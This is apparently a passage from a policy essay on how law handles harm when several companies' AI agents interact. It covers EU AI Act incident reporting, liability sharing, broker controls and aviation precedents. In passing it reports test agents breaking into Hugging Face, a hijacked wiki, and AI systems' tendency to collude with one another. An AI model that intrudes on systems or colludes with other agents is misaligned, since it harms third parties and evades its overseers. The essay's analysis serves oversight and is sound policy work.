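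The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to Legal 500, systems on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, unless one of its updates counts as a significant change.

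Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. But each provider does this for its own system, so two providers could both study the link between their agents without testing the agents together.

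The Omnibus also strengthened cooperation within a supply chain. Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies an AI model, tool or service for it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This would help a retailer's software vendor get information from the company that made the underlying model. It would probably not help the vendor get information from the first supplier, because that supplier's agent is a counterparty to the purchasing agent, not a part of it.

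### Incident reports under Article 73

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to a national authority. These include death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance on this duty in September 2025.

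In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) objected in January that the draft assumed one system and one event. They pointed to the German petrol stations and the Flash Crash, where harm came from programs reacting to one another. They also cited a cyberattack in which the attacker split the work into tasks that each looked innocent, so no single event was clearly reportable. They asked the Commission to cover interactions and cumulative harm, and to let outsiders and whistleblowers report incidents.

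The Act partly answers the first half of the objection. Its definition of a serious incident, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, includes incidents to which a system "directly or indirectly" leads, so a provider can't decline to report one merely because another company's agent contributed. But each provider still reports only on its own system, and the definition doesn't require anyone to connect three reports about the same event. Cumulative harm is a larger gap. If pricing agents add 3 cents to a litre of petrol, millions of drivers each lose a little money, and that loss doesn't fit any of the listed harms well.

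The final guidance might have closed these gaps, but it was still unpublished in early September 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and no final text seems to have appeared since. The critics had expected the guidance to become binding that August. The reporting duty itself probably did start on 2 August, because the timeline does not list Article 73 as postponed. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the duty covers very little before then.

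Even a complete set of incident reports would be split among different authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office has sole authority over systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model or by another company in the same group. The office receives the incident reports on those systems. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, while national authorities supervise most other systems. If the first supplier's agent came from the developer of its model and the carrier built its own agent on someone else's model, the two agents could have different supervisors. Two carriers that bought the same product in different forms could also have different supervisors.

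### What the rules for general-purpose models add

Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, have separate duties. If their models pose systemic risk, they must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. These duties matter more for the retailer's arrangement than the high-risk rules, because they already apply and don't depend on what an agent is used for.

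A voluntary code of practice from 2025 describes how developers can comply. Its safety chapter says that a model's features can be sources of systemic risk, including a tendency to collude with other AI systems and miscoordination or conflict with them. But the developer assesses these risks for one model and can't know which agents customers will connect. The code's rules on responsibility also cover only roles within the developer's own company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four that a developer must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance of risk.

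The break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing shows how uncertain the EU AI Act's reporting duty is. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) says it probably did not have to be reported, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. OpenAI told the AI Office anyway. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) treats the case as evidence that information-sharing requirements need to improve.

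Either reading is plausible because one of the models was already on sale, while the one mainly responsible was internal and had never been released. A company could therefore have to report only part of a joint attack, which would be strange, given that the agents worked together.

A later case exposed a different gap, in the deadlines for reporting incidents. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the code gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody had shown measurable harm to the wiki, so it was unclear which deadline applied. The notes OpenAI's staff saw in May were a similar early sign.

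Enforcement of the EU AI Act has started. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some about model security and monitoring after release. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

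### When three firms' agents cause one injury

Liability law governs who pays after harm occurs. Suppose the first supplier's agent asks the carrier for a truck to carry 200 cases at 12 kg each, or 2,400 kg, and leaves out 400 kg of pallets and packaging. The retailer's agent then adds 40 cases, or 480 kg. The carrier's agent calculates a total of 2,880 kg and accepts the change because the truck can carry 3,000 kg, but the real load is 3,280 kg. The truck can't stop in time and injures a motorist, who suffers losses of $300,000.

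Either change alone would have been safe. The load would have been 2,800 kg with only the packaging change and 2,880 kg with only the extra cases. The motorist could seek compensation in three ways, but each is harder because the agents belong to different companies.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, generally without proof that the manufacturer was careless. If a defective part causes the harm, the maker of the part can be liable as well. Under the American component parts doctrine, the maker of a sound part is usually not liable for a defect in the finished product unless it was substantially involved in designing the combination. Anita Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, points out that this doctrine assumes fixed components that somebody selected. When one agent picks others as it works, a court would have to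 decide whether that agent's developer "assembled" a product without choosing its parts. It's hard to identify any assembler in the truck case, because the retailer's agent chose the supplier and the supplier's agent chose the carrier.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is better suited to this. It covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they have to consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The motorist could argue that the booking agent was defective because it accepted weights without asking whether they included packaging, even though it was foreseeable that other companies' agents would leave packaging out. The directive covers injury and damage to private property, but not purely financial losses. If the retailer had lost sales because the truck arrived late,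 it would have to rely on its contracts.

The second route is to hold someone liable for what others do on their behalf. Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. An AI agent isn't an employee or a legal person, so a court could apply the rule only by analogy, and would then have to determine whose agent did what. Srinivasan argues that the chain of authorisation breaks once agents delegate across companies, because no person approved the particular combination. The analogy also gives the motorist little recourse against the supplier, since a company that hires an independent carrier is usually not liable for the carrier's carelessness.

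Reed and colleagues add that a company's responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine has never been absolute, but depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions the company took. Contract law is simpler. They cite a United Nations model law under which a company is bound by the deals its automated system makes, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was not behaving as intended. If the purchasing agent orders 2,000 cases instead of 200, the retailer would normally have to pay, but perhaps not if it had never ordered more than 300 before.

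### Dividing the loss

The third route is to sue all three companies for their shared responsibility. Suppose a court finds the carrier 50% responsible, the supplier 30% and the retailer 20%, and the carrier is bankrupt.

| Rule | Supplier pays | Retailer pays | Motorist receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $90,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with the missing share divided in proportion | $180,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 |

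Under joint and several liability, the motorist can demand the full $300,000 from either solvent company, which then has to recover the other's share. This protects the victim, but it exposes each owner to the risk that companies its agent chose, perhaps without asking, can't pay. Owners would have a reason to restrict their agents to well-insured counterparties, but that insurance may be hard to find. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that AIG and two other insurers want to exclude AI-related liabilities caused by systemic risks.

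Both rules require a way to measure the shares, and Srinivasan considers missing records the central obstacle. But even complete records might show that every agent acted reasonably. Outside product liability, a court usually needs to find that at least one defendant was careless before it can divide liability. In the truck case, the court could examine the owners' conduct instead of the agents', and ask whether a careful carrier would have connected a booking agent to strangers without defining "weight".

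California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. When three companies' systems interact, the wording seems to cover all three, since each at least used an AI system, though Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which of them loses this defence. The gap is that AB 316 leaves other defences in place, including evidence about causation and about the fault of others, so the carrier can still argue that the supplier's agent gave it the wrong weight.

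Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose a rule in advance. Besides the two in the table, she mentions a presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent, which hands out the work, is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. This would give a victim someone to sue, and it fits a system with one coordinator but fits a chain of equals badly. Reed and colleagues would keep the company that uses an AI system mainly responsible, while also holding suppliers responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That seems fairer, but it would take longer to argue in court.

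### Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, which Srinivasan describes as the first government framework specifically for such systems. The framework is voluntary and advises organisations to limit what their agents can do and access, to decide where a person must approve an action, and to test agents before and after deployment. The retailer could follow all of this for its purchasing agent, but it would still have no right to demand the same from the carrier.

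The Australian report is about the connection between organisations, but it creates no duties. Reid and colleagues state that they make no policy recommendations. Their account of who can act on each risk is still useful preparation for a law, because it separates problems a company could fix alone from those that need a common rule. They leave open whether the benefits of such a rule would justify its cost.

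In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms and holds named senior managers responsible for parts of their business. Reed and colleagues argue that this approach assumes the people in charge can foresee and control risks. Some risks arise only when technologies from several suppliers interact, so nobody in the supply chain may know about them until the firm starts using the system. They quote the FCA's Mills Review of 2026, which warned of a gap between the outcomes of AI decisions and the regulator's ability to identify who is responsible.

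The Mills Review also proposed AI-enabled supervision, in which the FCA would use AI to oversee firms. Such a system could in principle compare many banks' payment agents and detect a pattern that no single bank can see. It would need access to the banks' data, and it could miss the same problems the agents miss. It would also cover only the financial sector, so of the five agents in the example, the FCA would normally supervise only the bank's.

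### Brokers that have to check every order

The American market access rule imposes a legal duty on whoever runs a connection. Traders reach a stock exchange through brokers. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identity, without any checks along the way. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010.

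The rule requires a broker to have automatic controls that stop an order before it reaches the exchange if the order would take the customer over a preset credit limit, or if its price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it can't rely on a customer's promise to check its own orders. The broker must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

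This is a compulsory check that can block an order, with a named person responsible for it, and it doesn't require the broker to understand the customer's trading program. A marketplace for agents could work similarly. If the retailer had a limit of $20,000 and open orders worth $15,000, the marketplace would refuse an order for $7,600, whatever reason the purchasing agent gave.

A legal duty to control what a system sends out doesn't guarantee that the controls are adequate. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. The following year, the SEC fined it $12 million for inadequate controls, in the first case under the market access rule.

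The rule also applies to each customer separately, so the 60 shippers' agents could all stay within their limits while their bookings swing more widely every week. A marketplace would need a second duty to monitor the total across customers. Stock markets rely on separate measures for this, such as trading halts.

### Common rules in the air

Aviation shows how rules can apply across borders without a world government. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries agree on standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Each country enforces them on its own operators and has to notify ICAO where its rules differ. Countries recognise one another's certificates that meet the minimum standards. Over the high seas, which no country controls, the convention's common rules apply, and each aircraft's country of registration remains responsible for it.

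Some of these rules concern the interaction itself. Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system. When two such aircraft come too close, their systems exchange signals so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend. This works only if both crews obey. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, an air traffic controller told one crew to descend while its collision avoidance system was telling it to climb. The crew followed the controller and collided with the other aircraft, which was descending as its own system had instructed. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. ICAO later clarified that crews must follow the system even if a controller says otherwise.

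Neither collision avoidance system had failed, but there was no clear rule, known to everyone, about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. Agents will need similar rules, for instance on whether a cancellation overrides a confirmation that was sent earlier but arrives later.

### Where the precedents stop fitting

Both precedents rely on a licence that someone can withdraw. A broker that fails to check orders can lose its access to the exchange, and an airline can lose its permission to fly. A marketplace with members is similar enough for the comparison to be useful, but an open environment has no operator to license and no register to remove anyone from.

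Agents' messages are also harder to check than stock orders. A stock order has a price, a quantity and a few other fields, which a program can check in far less than a second, while an agent's message may be a paragraph of negotiation. A law could require fixed fields for the risky parts, such as amounts and account numbers, but not for everything agents discuss.

A common procedure works less well when some participants benefit from its failure. In aviation, no pilot gains from a collision, but the retailer and its suppliers want different prices, and two suppliers may both profit from an interaction that harms the retailer. Aircraft are also expensive and few, whereas an owner can start a thousand agents in an afternoon.

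Some transactions on the open web still go through licensed companies. A stranger's agent can send any message, but a payment from the retailer's bank account has to go through the bank. Legislators could require banks and payment networks to check payments without licensing every agent. This would limit fraud and runaway spending, but it would not address leaked secrets or harm from agents that never pay for anything.

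### Proposals for new duties

The case for compulsory traceability is the strongest, because most other measures depend on it. Srinivasan would require a record of every handoff and a standard identity that links each agent to its developer. Much of the technical work has begun. NIST announced an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and the OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording what agents do, but she finds no legal duty to use them. Such a duty should also require identifying the owner, since the developer of the carrier's agent may know nothing about the truck.

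Storage would cost little. At the earlier rate of 390 messages an hour, the five agents would exchange about 3.4 million messages a year. If the sender and the receiver each kept a 10-kilobyte record of each message, the records would take up about 68 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Security, staff and legal advice would cost far more, and these costs burden small companies most. A law could exempt low-value transactions, although an attacker might then split a large payment into small ones.

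Joint incident reports would address the gap in Article 73. The law could require all the companies involved to write a single report, but this could take months because each has a reason to blame the others. Writing it could also require competing suppliers to exchange price details, which competition law may forbid. It seems better for each company to report separately, using a shared reference number for the event, and for the authority to combine the reports. Companies may still fear that a report will be used against them. act legal notes the Commission's position that a report on a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the same assurance could apply here.

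Some events have no obvious reporter. The retailer may see only that prices went up. The outside channels that Fernández Ashman and colleagues want would help, because customers or researchers could report a pattern without knowing which agent caused it. Authorities would have to sort useful reports from many ordinary complaints.

Duties on platforms would extend the broker's obligation to agent marketplaces, which would have to check identities, enforce limits, watch totals and suspend dangerous participants. Platforms are well placed to do this, but the duties could harm competition. A large platform can spread the cost of compliance over millions of transactions, which a new one can't. A platform that also sells goods would be inspecting its rivals' orders. A law would probably have to bar it from using this data for its own trade and give suspended participants a quick appeal. Heavy duties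 could also drive agents to the open web, where nobody performs these checks.

The most ambitious proposal is a supervisor for the whole system that could see across companies and sectors and intervene. Fernández Ashman and colleagues mention legal experts who want monitoring to include explicit ways to stop a system, such as kill switches or circuit breakers. Only such a supervisor could connect a fault in a payment agent with empty trucks and unusual prices. It would also hold an extensive record of who trades with whom, giving thieves and hostile governments a single target. The power to halt many companies' agents could also cause serious harm if someone misused it or acted on a false alarm. The limits on shared monitoring described earlier would reduce only the privacy risk.

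A supervisor would also need authority over every participant. The AI Act applies to providers anywhere that sell in the EU and to systems whose outputs are used there. That helps with a known company in another country, but not much if the retailer is in California, the carrier is in Germany and nobody can identify who owns the agent that sent the false invoice. Even inside the EU, only a limited number of countries had named their contact points for the Act when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the Act's progress. Without a new supervisor, existing authorities could start by agreeing on a common format for incident reports and on who leads cross-border investigations.
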